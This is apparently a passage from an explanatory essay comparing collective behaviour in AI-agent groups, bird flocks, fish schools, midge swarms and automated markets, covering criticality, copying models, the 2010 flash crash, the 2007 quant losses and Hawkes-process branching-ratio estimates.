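Moltbook's discussions also show that a matching law can be misleading. In a branching process at its critical point, the depth and width of a tree of replies each grow with the square root of its size, so their product grows in proportion to size. The product grows the same way on Moltbook. But De Marzo and colleagues measured depth and width separately and found that a discussion four times as large was about 4.6 times as wide and only 15% deeper, whereas at a critical point both would have doubled. The agents were mostly replying to the original post, not setting off long chains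 of replies to each other.

This is evidence against near-criticality in ordinary discussions, but weaker evidence against it in the largest ones. The analysis of reply trees left out posts with 100 or more comments, which were 0.5% of posts but held about 62% of all comments. The researchers also had to exclude posts flooded by spam bots, and they couldn't verify how far people were steering the agents. In any case, the study compares agents with people, not with birds. Like the agents, people read shared records, remember and follow leaders, so Morris could accept every similarity the study found.

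A stronger reply comes from an episode in June 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a timed test used a small public wiki to help one another. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied 1,201 usernames that had written on pages about the test. For each edit, they could reconstruct what was visible beforehand, though not what the agent had read. An agent's chance of choosing an option was close to that option's share of the examples the agent could see. If 20% of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it in their own.

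Influence was also fairly local, even though the whole wiki was open to everyone. When agents first added to an existing page, they chose one from the latest 100 edits 89% of the time. When the usual wording on that page differed from the usual wording in recent edits, they followed the page 72% of the time. An agent that could read everything may therefore still have something like a neighbourhood. Similarly, some of the July agents set up personal mailboxes as their main list of messages grew too long.

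The wiki agents kept nothing once their runs ended, so only the pages could carry habits forward. For choices between two wordings, A and B, De Marzo and colleagues fitted this rule:

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

Here ρ is the share of A already on the page, μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A when it sees only B, and μ_B is the chance of the reverse. The rule gives a straight line, unlike the S-curve in the opinion experiments. If all the agents read one common record, the share of A would therefore settle on average at μ_A/(μ_A + μ_B), wherever it started, with no second stable state and no tipping point. For names the agents had coined themselves, μ_A and μ_B added up to only about 0.09, so the pull towards that level would be weak, and whoever wrote first could influence the group for a long time. Agents may follow different rules for picking words and taking sides.

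Simple copying models without leaders, prestige or goals reproduced much of what the group did. In one, each newcomer started a page with probability 0.26 and otherwise picked a random line from the last 100 edits. About 2.8% of pages in this model attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki. This counts against the idea that agents need prestige or a shared culture to gather in one place and adopt common habits. But an agent gives up nothing by copying a username, and the models do not cover agents that accept assignments, obey a veto or risk their own task for the group. Morris's case rests mainly on behaviour of that kind.

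## Are animal groups really near a critical point?

The dispute over whether language agents resemble starlings would matter less if starlings were not near a critical point. The case that they are depends mainly on the measurements from Rome, in which deviations in both direction and speed were correlated across the entire flock. These two correlations need separate explanations, and the one for direction does not involve a critical point.

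### Why turns travel so far

The Goldstone argument, that gentle turns meet almost no resistance, applies to a flock circling over its roost because no heading is better than another. In standard models, the resistance between two neighbours grows with the square of the angle between them. Suppose a row of birds bends by 30 degrees from one end to the other. If the whole bend falls between two neighbours, the resistance is 30², or 900 units. If it is spread evenly over 30 pairs, each pair differs by one degree and the total is only 30 units. Over 300 pairs, the total is 3. The longest, gentlest bends therefore meet the least resistance, and small errors by individual birds constantly produce them. As a result, the deviations of birds far apart are correlated, however large the flock is.

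Some groups are less free to turn. Cavagna, Culla and colleagues (2021), in *Marginal speed confinement resolves the conflict between correlation and control*, point out that homing pigeons, migrating birds and jackdaws flying to a roost have a particular direction to follow, so their deviations might be related quite differently. The argument also doesn't apply to agents choosing between answers A and B, because they can't shift gradually from one to the other. It could apply to agents that estimate a price mainly by adjusting to each other. With little outside evidence to anchor the estimate, large parts of the group could drift together without being near a critical point.

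### Speed control without a spring

Starlings in a flock typically cruise at about 12 metres a second, give or take 2. The Goldstone argument doesn't cover speed. Bialek and colleagues explained it with a model in which each bird's speed is pulled very weakly toward the cruising speed, as if by a spring. Their critical point, where this pull vanishes, is different from the boundary between order and disorder.

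Cavagna and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier model, rule out the boundary between order and disorder because the flocks' polarization is typically above 0.9. They also found a serious problem with the weak spring. New recordings from 2019 and 2020 had extended their data to flocks of between about 10 and 3,000 birds, and the small flocks flew no faster than the large ones. With a weak spring they should have. The model's typical flock speed is

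s = (v₀/2)·[1 + √(1 + 4T/(N·g·v₀²))]

where v₀ is the preferred cruising speed, N is the number of birds, g is the stiffness of the spring and T is the strength of random errors. Suppose T/(g·v₀²) is 60. A flock of 3,000 then flies only 2% faster than the birds prefer, but a flock of ten flies three times as fast as they prefer, at 36 metres a second.

Small flocks fly too fast in this model because there are more possible three-dimensional velocities at high speeds than at low ones, just as a large sphere has more surface than a small one. Random errors therefore tend to push speeds up. Birds that copy each other closely speed up together, and only their springs hold them back. A stiffer spring would keep small flocks at a sensible speed, but it would also shorten the correlations in large ones. To get both right, birds would have to readjust the stiffness whenever the flock changed size,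 and in small flocks the range of suitable values almost disappears. The researchers thought it very unlikely that birds do this.

They replaced the spring with a rule they call marginal speed control, in which the penalty for flying at speed v is

V(v) = (λ/v₀⁶)·(v² − v₀²)⁴

and λ sets its overall strength. Close to the cruising speed, the force that pulls a bird back grows roughly with the cube of its deviation. At 10% above cruising speed, the force is more than a thousand times what it is at 1%, whereas a spring would pull only ten times as hard.

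A bird that speeds up slightly therefore feels almost no pull back to its normal speed. Its neighbours match it, their neighbours match them, and the change fades very slowly with distance. A bird that speeds up a lot feels a strong pull back, which also keeps the whole flock from flying too fast. Small changes travel less far when the random errors are large, because large errors keep pushing birds to speeds where the penalty is steep. The penalty then acts much like a spring and shortens the correlations. In a simplified calculation, the correlation length is proportional to 1/√T, where T is the strength of the random errors, so cutting T to a quarter doubles the correlation length.

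Low noise also keeps the flock highly ordered. With one set of parameter values, the team's simulated flocks reproduced the order, long-range correlations and speeds of real flocks. The rule seems plausible for birds, since starlings use energy freely in their evening displays but aerodynamics limits how fast or slowly they can fly. But nobody has measured it in an individual starling, and Cavagna and colleagues accept that a more complicated mechanism might fit equally well.

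Whether such a flock counts as near-critical depends partly on the definition. The new theory still has a critical point, but it lies at zero noise, where order is perfect. Romanczuk and Daniels (2022), in *Phase Transitions and Criticality in the Collective Behavior of Animals*, argue that only models at criticality can explain the correlations in speed. But a flock can approach this kind of critical point just by copying accurately, without a delicate balance between order and disorder. The earlier estimate of how close flocks are to criticality is also much less convincing, because it assumed an ordinary spring.

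A flock with marginal control would pass on small changes in speed and damp large ones. The groups in the opinion experiments did almost the opposite, ignoring dissenters when there were few of them and giving way when there were many.

### Startled fish

Fish allow a more direct test, because researchers can count how many react when one startles. Sosna, Twomey and colleagues (2019), in *Individual and collective encoding of risk in animal groups*, filmed groups of 40 young golden shiners in a tank with 4 centimetres of water. After an hour, an automatic sprayer released either plain water or Schreckstoff, a substance that leaks from torn fish skin and so suggests a recent predator attack.

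Golden shiners often startle for no visible reason, and other fish may follow. The researchers relied on these spontaneous false alarms because, if they had frightened the whole group with one stimulus, they could not have told which fish were reacting to the stimulus and which were reacting to each other.

After their first exposure to Schreckstoff, the fish moved about 2 centimetres closer together and startled more often, and the average cascade grew by about one fish. On the third exposure, after no attack had followed the first two, they still startled more often, but they kept their usual spacing and the cascades stayed at their usual size.

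Sosna and colleagues tested whether frightened fish reacted more readily to their neighbours or were just closer to them, by looking at which fish responded first to a startle. The best predictors were how far away the startled fish was and how large it looked compared with the others in view. Schreckstoff, the alarm substance, made no detectable difference to this relationship. In simulations, the tighter spacing was enough to produce the larger cascades, while a change in responsiveness alone was not. The danger changed who influenced whom, and how strongly, while leaving the rule each fish followed much the same.

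Poel, Daniels and colleagues (2021) used these recordings in *Subcritical escape waves in schooling fish* to estimate how far the schools were from a critical point. They moved the fish closer together or further apart in simulations, recalculated what each one could see, and tested how a startle would spread. In their model, a fish responds to the share of its visible neighbours that have startled. Nearby bodies block the view in a tight school, so each fish sees fewer others and each one it sees has more influence on it.

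Poel and colleagues measured sensitivity as the share of the school that flees after two fish startle at once, minus the share that flees after one does. This difference is small far below the critical point, where almost no fish flee in either case, and far above it, where almost all do. It is greatest near the critical point, where the school best distinguishes a weak signal from a slightly stronger one.

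| School of 40 | Typical distance to nearest neighbour, in body lengths | Sensitivity | Extra fish that flee when two startle instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm substance | 1.23 | 0.035 | 1.4 |
| After the alarm substance | 0.68 | 0.058 | 2.3 |
| Most sensitive simulated school | 0.3 to 0.4 | about 0.2 | about 8 |

At the critical point, the schools would have been 5.9 times as sensitive as before the alarm and 3.4 times as sensitive as after it. So they were below the critical point (subcritical) both times, but closer to it after the alarm. They could hardly have passed it by crowding together, because the spacing at which they would be most sensitive is about as tight as their bodies allow.

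The sensitivities come from the model, since only one fish started each cascade in the recordings. Captive-bred fish in shallow water may also behave differently from wild ones, and a real predator would stay in view and frighten more fish directly. Poel and colleagues suggest that such conditions could bring a school closer to the critical point or past it.

### The cost of false alarms

A school at maximum sensitivity amplifies mistakes as well as real signals. Sosna and colleagues note that false alarms make up a large share of all alarms in nature, probably because missing a real threat is much worse than fleeing for nothing.

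A school below the critical point can limit the damage because its response stays roughly in proportion to the number of fish that startle independently. With a branching ratio of 0.5, one nervous fish sets off one other on average, directly or indirectly, so two flee. If eight fish see a heron, about 16 flee. With a branching ratio of 0.95, one nervous fish alone would cause about 20 fish to flee in a large school, including itself.

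Poel and colleagues weighed the two kinds of error against each other. Leaving out a constant, the cost to an individual fish is

cost = r·p_false + p_missed

where p_false is the chance that it flees from a harmless disturbance and p_missed is the chance that it fails to flee from a predator. The weight r rises when harmless disturbances become more common compared with predators, or when a needless escape becomes more costly compared with a missed predator.

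Suppose a fish in a loose school flees from 5% of harmless disturbances and misses 60% of predators, while a fish in a tight school flees from 30% and misses 20%. The loss is the fraction of predators missed plus r times the fraction of harmless disturbances fled from. If r is 0.2, the loss is 0.61 in the loose school and 0.26 in the tight one, so the tight school is better. If harmless disturbances become ten times as common, r rises to 2 and the losses become 0.70 and 0.80, so the loose school is better.

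In the researchers' simulations, fish in safe or noisy surroundings did best about two body lengths apart, where they also had the clearest view of a predator. In very dangerous surroundings, they did best near or beyond the critical point. The special ability to distinguish signals that fish have at the critical point helped them only at intermediate levels of risk. Anyone running a group of agents faces a similar choice if one agent's warning can make the others stop work.

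Natural selection may also push groups away from criticality. Romanczuk and Daniels describe a simulation of prey that evolved under attack from a predator. Groups lost the fewest members at the transition between disorder and order, but small differences in behaviour also had the largest effect there on which individuals survived. Selection therefore acted fastest at that point and drove the population deep into the ordered regime, where groups lost more members.

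### Shoals and swarms that do look critical

Some animals probably do live near a critical point. Sulphur mollies are small fish that crowd at the surface of sulphurous springs in southern Mexico, where the water holds little oxygen. When a bird attacks, they dive, and the dive spreads across the shoal like a stadium wave. Smaller waves also occur without any bird. In April 2018 researchers made 89 videos of these smaller waves in a pond, with several hundred thousand fish in view.

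The waves covered from a tenth of a square metre to about 100 square metres, and no size was typical. Waves larger than 10 square metres were roughly 20 times rarer than waves larger than one square metre. The researchers built a model in which the surface is a grid of patches, each of which can dive, stay under for a while and resurface. A patch dives spontaneously or because neighbouring patches have. The settings that best matched the videos lay at the boundary between small waves that die out and constant activity across the whole shoal. Fluctuations in the videos also grew with the area examined, as expected near a critical point, although the rate varied from day to day.

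This fits the golden shiner results better than it might seem. Birds attack these shoals very often, and repeated waves make the attacks less successful, so the mollies have good reason to accept many false alarms.

Midge swarms are the best-known case in which animals seem to be near-critical without flying in a common direction. Attanasi and co-workers used finite-size scaling to argue in 2014 that wild swarms are near-critical. In a small group, the spacing at which sensitivity peaks depends on the number of members, so a swarm that stays near its peak must change its spacing as it grows. Romanczuk and Daniels mention the related proposal that swarms reach the critical point by adjusting their numbers.

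*Collective animal motion* (2026) gives the details of the field data, which cover swarms of 69 to 781 midges. Near a critical point, the susceptibility χ should grow with the width L of the swarm as

χ ∝ L^(γ/ν)

and the measured values are γ = 0.9 ± 0.2 and ν = 0.35 ± 0.1. A swarm twice as wide would then be about six times as sensitive, although the uncertainties make this a rough figure. The field studies also assumed that finite-size scaling holds, and they combined swarms of different species filmed over many years.

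The more serious doubt is about what causes the correlations. Poel and colleagues note that small laboratory swarms do not look near-critical, and that the effect of wind gusts on wild swarms remains an open question. *Whodunnit?* (2026), another study of midges, cites an experiment that found environmental disturbances can induce correlations in a swarm. A gust that pushes many midges at once could make them look as if they were responding to each other over long distances.

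The problem extends well beyond midges. In *Colloquium*, a review of criticality in living systems, Muñoz (2018) warns that a hidden shared input can produce statistical signs of criticality in a system far from a critical point. Even a simple random walk can produce cascades with no typical size, and many published claims of such patterns have failed stricter statistical tests. Language agents that share a model and read the same news would be especially likely to show false signs of criticality.

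### Recent experiments

Newer work mostly supports near-criticality, often under particular conditions. *Signatures of criticality in turning avalanches of schooling fish* (2023) examined sudden turns that spread through groups of 8 to 50 black neon tetras and found several of the expected signs of criticality. *Statistical Physics of Fish Collective Motion* (2026) also reports cascades in fish schools that are consistent with near-criticality.

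In *Experimental evidence of stress-induced critical state in schooling fish*, Lin, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) varied group size and stress in rummy-nose tetras. According to the Laboratory of Theoretical Physics in Toulouse (2025), where one of the researchers works, stressed fish changed how they interacted, which pushed the school towards a critical state. Golden shiners under threat also moved towards a critical state, but by changing their spacing. Different species may therefore become more sensitive in different ways.

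Experiments on ants can measure a group's sensitivity by disturbing the group instead of inferring it from fluctuations. *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size in ant collectives* (2025) found that groups of ants responded most strongly to an artificial leader at a particular group size. If that holds more widely, adding members could make a group more or less responsive, depending on its starting size.

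### How to measure the distance

The reviews only partly agree on the criticality hypothesis. Muñoz judged the evidence for it across biology to be robust in some cases and doubtful in others. Romanczuk and Daniels note that animal groups usually have between about ten and a thousand members, far too few for a sharp critical point as physicists define it. Sensitivity still peaks in groups of this size, but the peak is broad. Romanczuk and Daniels also think it impractical, and perhaps impossible, to sort animal groups into the universal classes that physicists use for materials.

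They also say that more researchers now ask how far a group is from a critical point and whether it can change that distance, rather than whether it sits exactly at one. How animals would do this is largely unknown, since each one sees only its surroundings and the critical point is a property of the whole group.

This work does not imply that a group of machines will be near a critical point by default. Even for drones programmed with rules taken from fish, *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) says it is unclear whether real swarms switch sharply and reliably between states. Language agents did not evolve under predation, and their designers choose which other agents each one reads.

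The methods apply to AI agents more readily than the results do. An operator could plant a false report with one agent, then with two, and compare how many others act on it, the same comparison Poel and colleagues simulated. Repeating the test with more or fewer links between agents would show whether the group is on the quiet side of the peak in that difference, where few agents respond, or on the sensitive side, where many do.

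Measuring a group's distance from the critical point once would not be enough, because that distance can change with conditions. For AI agents, the counterpart of spacing between animals might be how many other agents each one reads, or how few sources it relies on. During an outage, hundreds of agents that normally work separately might all start following the same incident log. Each agent would still respond to a given message as it did before, so tests of single agents would show no change, but a false report could spread much further.

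## What caused the flash crashes in automated markets?

Markets are the best-documented case of fast programs reacting to each other, because electronic exchanges record every trade and the accounts on both sides of it. That is far more than biologists can learn by filming a school of fish. The two failures researchers have studied most closely, in August 2007 and May 2010, happened long before language agents existed. The programs followed much narrower rules than language agents do, and people were trading alongside them.

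### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

The main official account of the 6 May 2010 crash comes from two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary. News about European government debt had already unsettled investors that day, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones share index was down about 2.5%.

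The trouble centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Orders waiting to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion. Anyone who wants to sell at once has to accept these orders, starting with the highest-priced, so the price falls quickly when there are few of them. Traders call a good supply of such orders liquidity.

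At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had previously sold the same number of contracts using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and that sale took more than five hours.

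| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sale begins. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, are among the first buyers. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders rapidly resell contracts to each other. They trade over 27,000 but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
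| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises. |
| 2:51 | The mutual fund company's sale ends. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the fall. |

The volume rule made matters worse. When fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises without any new long-term buyers, and a program that sells a fixed share of the volume sells faster. The rule looks cautious because heavy trading often means that many people are willing to buy.

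Suppose other traders resell each contract k times within a minute. Every contract the program sells then adds 1 + k to the volume, and the program responds by selling 9% of that. The branching ratio of this loop is

n = 0.09(1 + k)

If each contract is resold once, n is 0.18 and the loop increases the program's selling by about a fifth. With five resales, n is 0.54 and the selling more than doubles. With just over ten, n reaches 1. This is only a rough model, because contracts are interchangeable and there is no record of how often each one changed hands. But the 27,000 contracts in those 15 seconds were about 49% of all trading, so the total was around 55,000. Under the 9% rule, the program had to sell about 5,000 more contracts in response to that burst alone.

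The shortage of buyers probably explains more of the crash's depth than the size of the sale does. Before the pause, the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes as the price fell. Afterwards it sold the remaining 40,000 in less than six minutes, almost three times as fast, while the price rose. The clearest difference was in the supply of buyers. Just before the pause, waiting buy orders had dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The two causes are hard to separate, however, because the sale helped use up the buy orders.

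### What the fast traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, checked this with records of every E-mini trade that day and the three days before, from over 15,000 accounts. They identified the accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200 on a typical day, as market makers.

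On the three earlier days, the high-frequency traders tended to buy just before the price rose and sell just before it fell. They normally did 34% of the aggressive buying, which means accepting a price someone else has offered. They accounted for 58% of the last 100 contracts bought this way before the price rose, but only 15% of the first 100 at the new price. This fits the theory that faster traders take offers that slower traders have not yet updated.

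Kirilenko and colleagues then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. As the price collapsed, this relationship changed significantly for market makers but not for high-frequency traders. Like the high-frequency traders, each of the golden shiners under threat kept much the same rule while the conditions around it changed. Testing these trading programs on a calm day would have revealed nothing unusual.

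The fast traders also could absorb very little of the sale. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and those of the market makers never exceeded 1,500. In the 13 minutes before the pause, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. Another group bought most of the difference and was probably selling shares at the same time to offset those purchases.

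This evidence shows only that the high-frequency traders did not change their habits. Selling 2,000 contracts into a market with hardly any buyers could do great damage even if they did the same every day. The data also cover only completed trades, so they would not show a trader withdrawing thousands of offers to buy, and withdrawn offers were a large part of what went wrong.

### One pause that helped and many that hurt

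The five-second pause came from an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Many investors place stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. One stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, starting a cascade. The safeguard pauses trading when such a cascade would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or about 0.6%. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. An auction then sets a new starting price.

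The five-second pause was too short for most people to do much, but long enough for programs to place new orders. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. The regulators took this as evidence that a pause can work, though we can't tell from a single case how far the price would have fallen without one.

The stock market had a second crisis at about the same time, and pauses contributed to that one. Many firms' trading programs stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. According to MarketWatch's summary, they wondered whether the data were wrong and whether exchanges would later cancel their trades. Because so many prices were falling at once, some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms offered to trade at worse prices or in smaller amounts, and a significant number left the market entirely.

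For some shares, no real offers remained. Market makers had to quote prices at all times, so they kept placeholder quotes that they never expected anyone to accept. Orders to trade at any price were now filled at those quotes, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their earlier price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at least 60% away from the earlier price, and the exchanges cancelled them after the close.

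This second crisis combined a cascade with a common cause. The cascade began in the E-mini, and trading spread the fall to shares. The firms that withdrew had similar safety rules and saw the same falling prices, so they did not need to copy each other. Each pause was sensible for the firm that used it, but together the pauses removed the buyers that everyone was relying on. A company that makes every agent stop work when something looks wrong could create the same problem, particularly if other agents depend on their output.

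The regulators responded with a trial of trading pauses that applied across all US markets. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. The trial covered the S&P 500 from June 2010 and about a thousand shares from September. Market-wide pauses already existed, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them.

### Broken links between markets

According to the official account, arbitrageurs spread the fall from one market to another. When the E-mini became cheaper than the shares it represents, they bought E-minis and sold either those shares or SPY, a fund that holds them. Such trades bring prices back into line, but the selling also pushes down the prices of the shares and SPY.

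Another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) suggests that the bigger problem was a failure of these links. Yueshen explains in *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge) that just before the crash, the prices of the same shares on different exchanges stopped matching. The shares where this happened first were also the first to crash.

About a dozen US exchanges traded the same shares. Suppose each has the same amount of buying interest, and its price falls in proportion to how much of that interest a sale uses up. If arbitrage spreads a sale evenly across 12 exchanges, each price falls slightly. If the links between exchanges fail, the exchange where the sale takes place absorbs all of it, and its price falls 12 times as far.

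The failure of the links seems to have cost the mutual fund company a lot of money, because it sold most of its contracts afterwards. At one point E-minis were on offer for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate the company's extra cost at between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the whole sale. Although the company was selling into a rising price, the E-mini recovered more slowly than SPY, probably because the company kept selling.

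Yueshen calls the evidence "suggestive". Arbitrage may have broken down because prices were already becoming dangerous, which would make the breakdown an early symptom of the crash. Yueshen also writes that the true cause remains unknown, and lists a technical glitch and a single fraudulent trader among the other possible causes. The official account and this one can both be partly right, because arbitrage could have spread the fall to shares for several minutes before it broke down.

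If Menkveld and Yueshen are right, cutting the links between programs can block help as well as stop trouble from spreading. Among language agents, the equivalent of a distant buyer would be an agent that has spare capacity or knows that a message is false.

### The losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the world's most consistently profitable hedge funds suddenly lost heavily. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far. Almost all of the funds used computer models to pick shares. They bought shares their models rated highly and short-sold an equal value of shares rated poorly. Short-selling means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Because the two sides were equal in value, a general rise or fall in the market should have made little difference to the funds.

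*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) proposed that one or more large funds quickly sold their holdings, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. The sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and buying back short-sold shares raised the prices of shares those funds had also shorted. The other funds lost money on both sides and had to reduce their own positions, which moved prices further in the same directions. Funds whose holdings overlapped most with those of the first seller lost the most.

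The funds keep their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo used a simple imaginary portfolio as a measuring instrument. It gives each share i the weight

wᵢ = −(1/N)(Rᵢ − R_m)

where N is the number of shares, Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day and R_m is the average return of all the shares. The portfolio therefore buys yesterday's losers and short-sells yesterday's winners. It profits when prices bounce back and loses when they keep going the same way, as they do when someone has a very large amount to sell.

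In a second paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) ran a version of this portfolio that traded on five-minute price changes. When it held each position for an hour, it lost an average of 0.62% on 8 August. In July, the standard deviation of its daily averages had been about 0.035%. They inferred a short burst of forced selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until about 1 p.m.

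Liquidity then seems to have vanished here too. By 2007, hedge funds had taken over much of the work of buying what others urgently wanted to sell. Unlike official market makers, they had no duty to keep trading, and Khandani and Lo think some of them stopped on 8 August after two days of losses. Prices reversed sharply on 10 August. Anyone who had bought the losers and shorted the winners on 8 August and held for five days would have made 8.2%.

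The quick recovery is good evidence against the explanation that bad news had shown all the funds' models to be wrong, because prices should then have stayed at their new levels. The wider share market had also moved little on 7 and 8 August. The funds' common strategy was still essential, because it determined which funds the first sale would hurt. The events of August 2007 look like a cascade that spread through shared holdings, and the first sale would have done much less harm to other funds if their portfolios had been more varied.

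Khandani and Lo stress that all this is speculative and rests on indirect evidence. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought even the people directly involved may not have seen the whole picture.

Debt made the cascade much stronger. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money and uses it to support $400 million of purchases and $400 million of short sales, a leverage of 8 to 1. If prices move against it by 1% on both the purchases and the short sales, it loses $8 million, or 8% of its capital. To get back to 8 to 1, it must close $64 million of its positions, or 8% of them. With leverage of 2 to 1, the same price move would force it to close only 2%.

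Suppose also that when all such funds close 1% of their positions, prices move against them by another 0.1%. At 8 to 1, each 1% loss then leads to a further 0.8% loss. The κ in Kohli's formula is therefore 0.8, and an initial loss of 1% grows to 5%. At 4 to 1, κ is 0.4 and the total loss is 1.7%. Leverage between 4 and 10 to 1 was common among these funds. Thin liquidity has the same effect as more debt, because each sale moves the price further.

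Khandani and Lo calculate that a fund using one popular strategy with 8 to 1 leverage would have lost 24% of its capital between the morning of 1 August and the close on 7 August. If it then halved its leverage, it would still have been about 15% below its starting capital after prices fully recovered.

### Thousands of smaller crashes

Most sudden price moves are far smaller and shorter than these two. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and co-workers counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in US shares between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. To be counted, a price had to move at least ten times in a row in the same direction and change by more than 0.8%. They argued that markets behave differently at speeds too fast for people to react, because only programs interact at those speeds. They attributed the crashes and spikes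 to crowds of programs using similar strategies.

The count is less controversial than the "ecology". One large order can meet the definition without any interaction between programs. If only a few shares are on offer at each price, the order uses up the shares at one price after another and produces a run of ten moves. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon blamed most such events on a type of order that trades on several exchanges at once, and on US rules that protected only the best price at each exchange. Price records don't identify the traders, so they can't show whether an event involved one program or many.

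### How much of the trading triggers more trading?

Physicists have tried to answer this for the whole market by estimating its branching ratio. Their usual tool is the Hawkes model, which researchers also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In this model, the expected rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the rate of events with outside causes, such as news. The sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. The kernel φ describes how much an event raises the rate of further events and how quickly this effect fades. The area under φ is the branching ratio, n.

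In this model, n is also the fraction of events triggered by other events. An event with an outside cause leads on average to 1/(1 − n) events, including itself. All but the first are triggered, so triggered events make up a fraction n of the total.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted the model to over 24 million changes in the E-mini's price between 1998 and 2010, taking the price as the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. The branching ratio rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 onwards. By this measure, an outside event led to about 1.4 price changes in 1998 and at least 3.3 a decade later. They linked the rise to automated trading and hoped the ratio might help predict flash crashes.

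In 2013, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud argued instead that the best-fitting Hawkes model had a branching ratio of about 1 throughout, so the market had always been at its critical point and automation had not moved it closer.

Much of the disagreement comes from the kernel. Filimonov and Sornette used an exponential kernel, in which an event's influence fades by the same proportion every second. The other team used a power-law kernel, in which influence fades with a very long tail, as the rate of aftershocks does after an earthquake. The table compares an exponential kernel with a typical time of one second and a power-law kernel with a tail exponent of 0.35. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014) used that exponent in simulations in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*.

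| Time since an event | Direct effects still to come, exponential kernel | Direct effects still to come, power-law kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.005% | 43% |
| 10 minutes | practically none | 11% |
| 1 hour | practically none | 6% |
| 1 day | practically none | 2% |

With the exponential kernel, a price change at 11 a.m. can't directly explain one at noon, so the model attributes the later change to something more recent or an outside cause. The power-law kernel allows the small effects of thousands of earlier changes to add up, so the model attributes hardly any changes to outside causes.

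Hardiman and Bouchaud also found a way to estimate the ratio without choosing a kernel. It requires only counting the events in many periods of equal length:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean count / variance of the count)

If events are independent, the variance equals the mean and n is 0. With a mean of 100, n is 0.5 if the variance is 400 and 0.9 if the variance is 10,000.

The estimate then depends on the length of the period instead of the kernel. With 30-second periods, the estimates rose over the years, much as Filimonov and Sornette had reported. But trading had also become much faster. When Hardiman and Bouchaud halved the period every 18 months to allow for this, the estimate stayed level. After eight halvings in 12 years, 30 seconds in 2010 corresponds to about two hours in 1998. The estimate for 2010 approached 1 as the period lengthened, and beyond a few minutes, each tenfold increase cut the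 remaining distance from 1 by more than half.

Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) that a ratio near 1 can be an illusion. They simulated independent events whose average rate sometimes changed. The true ratio was 0 because no event triggered another, but the fitted Hawkes model gave a value close to 1. A few unusually long gaps between events also pushed the estimate up when the model used a power-law kernel. The real data contain such gaps. The longest was over ten times the 99th percentile, compared with about three times in simulated Hawkes data.

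The same illusion could easily appear in records of agents' failures. Suppose a thousand agents have no contact with each other. In half of all hours their tasks are easy and together they make 50 errors on average, and in the other half the tasks are hard and they make 150. Within each hour the errors are independent. The hourly count has a mean of 100 and a variance of 100 + 50² = 2,600, so Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula gives a branching ratio of 0.80. An engineer would conclude that other errors caused four in five of the errors, although they caused none.

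Short periods miss slow effects and make the ratio too low, as Filimonov and Sornette accept. Long periods include more changes in outside conditions, which make it too high. Hardiman and Bouchaud tried to remove the regular daily pattern of trading, but irregular changes are harder to remove. They also argue that a ratio of 1 follows only if the Hawkes model describes markets exactly, which they doubt. The timing of events alone can't settle the disagreement, because a slow chain of reactions and a slow change in outside conditions can leave almost the same record.

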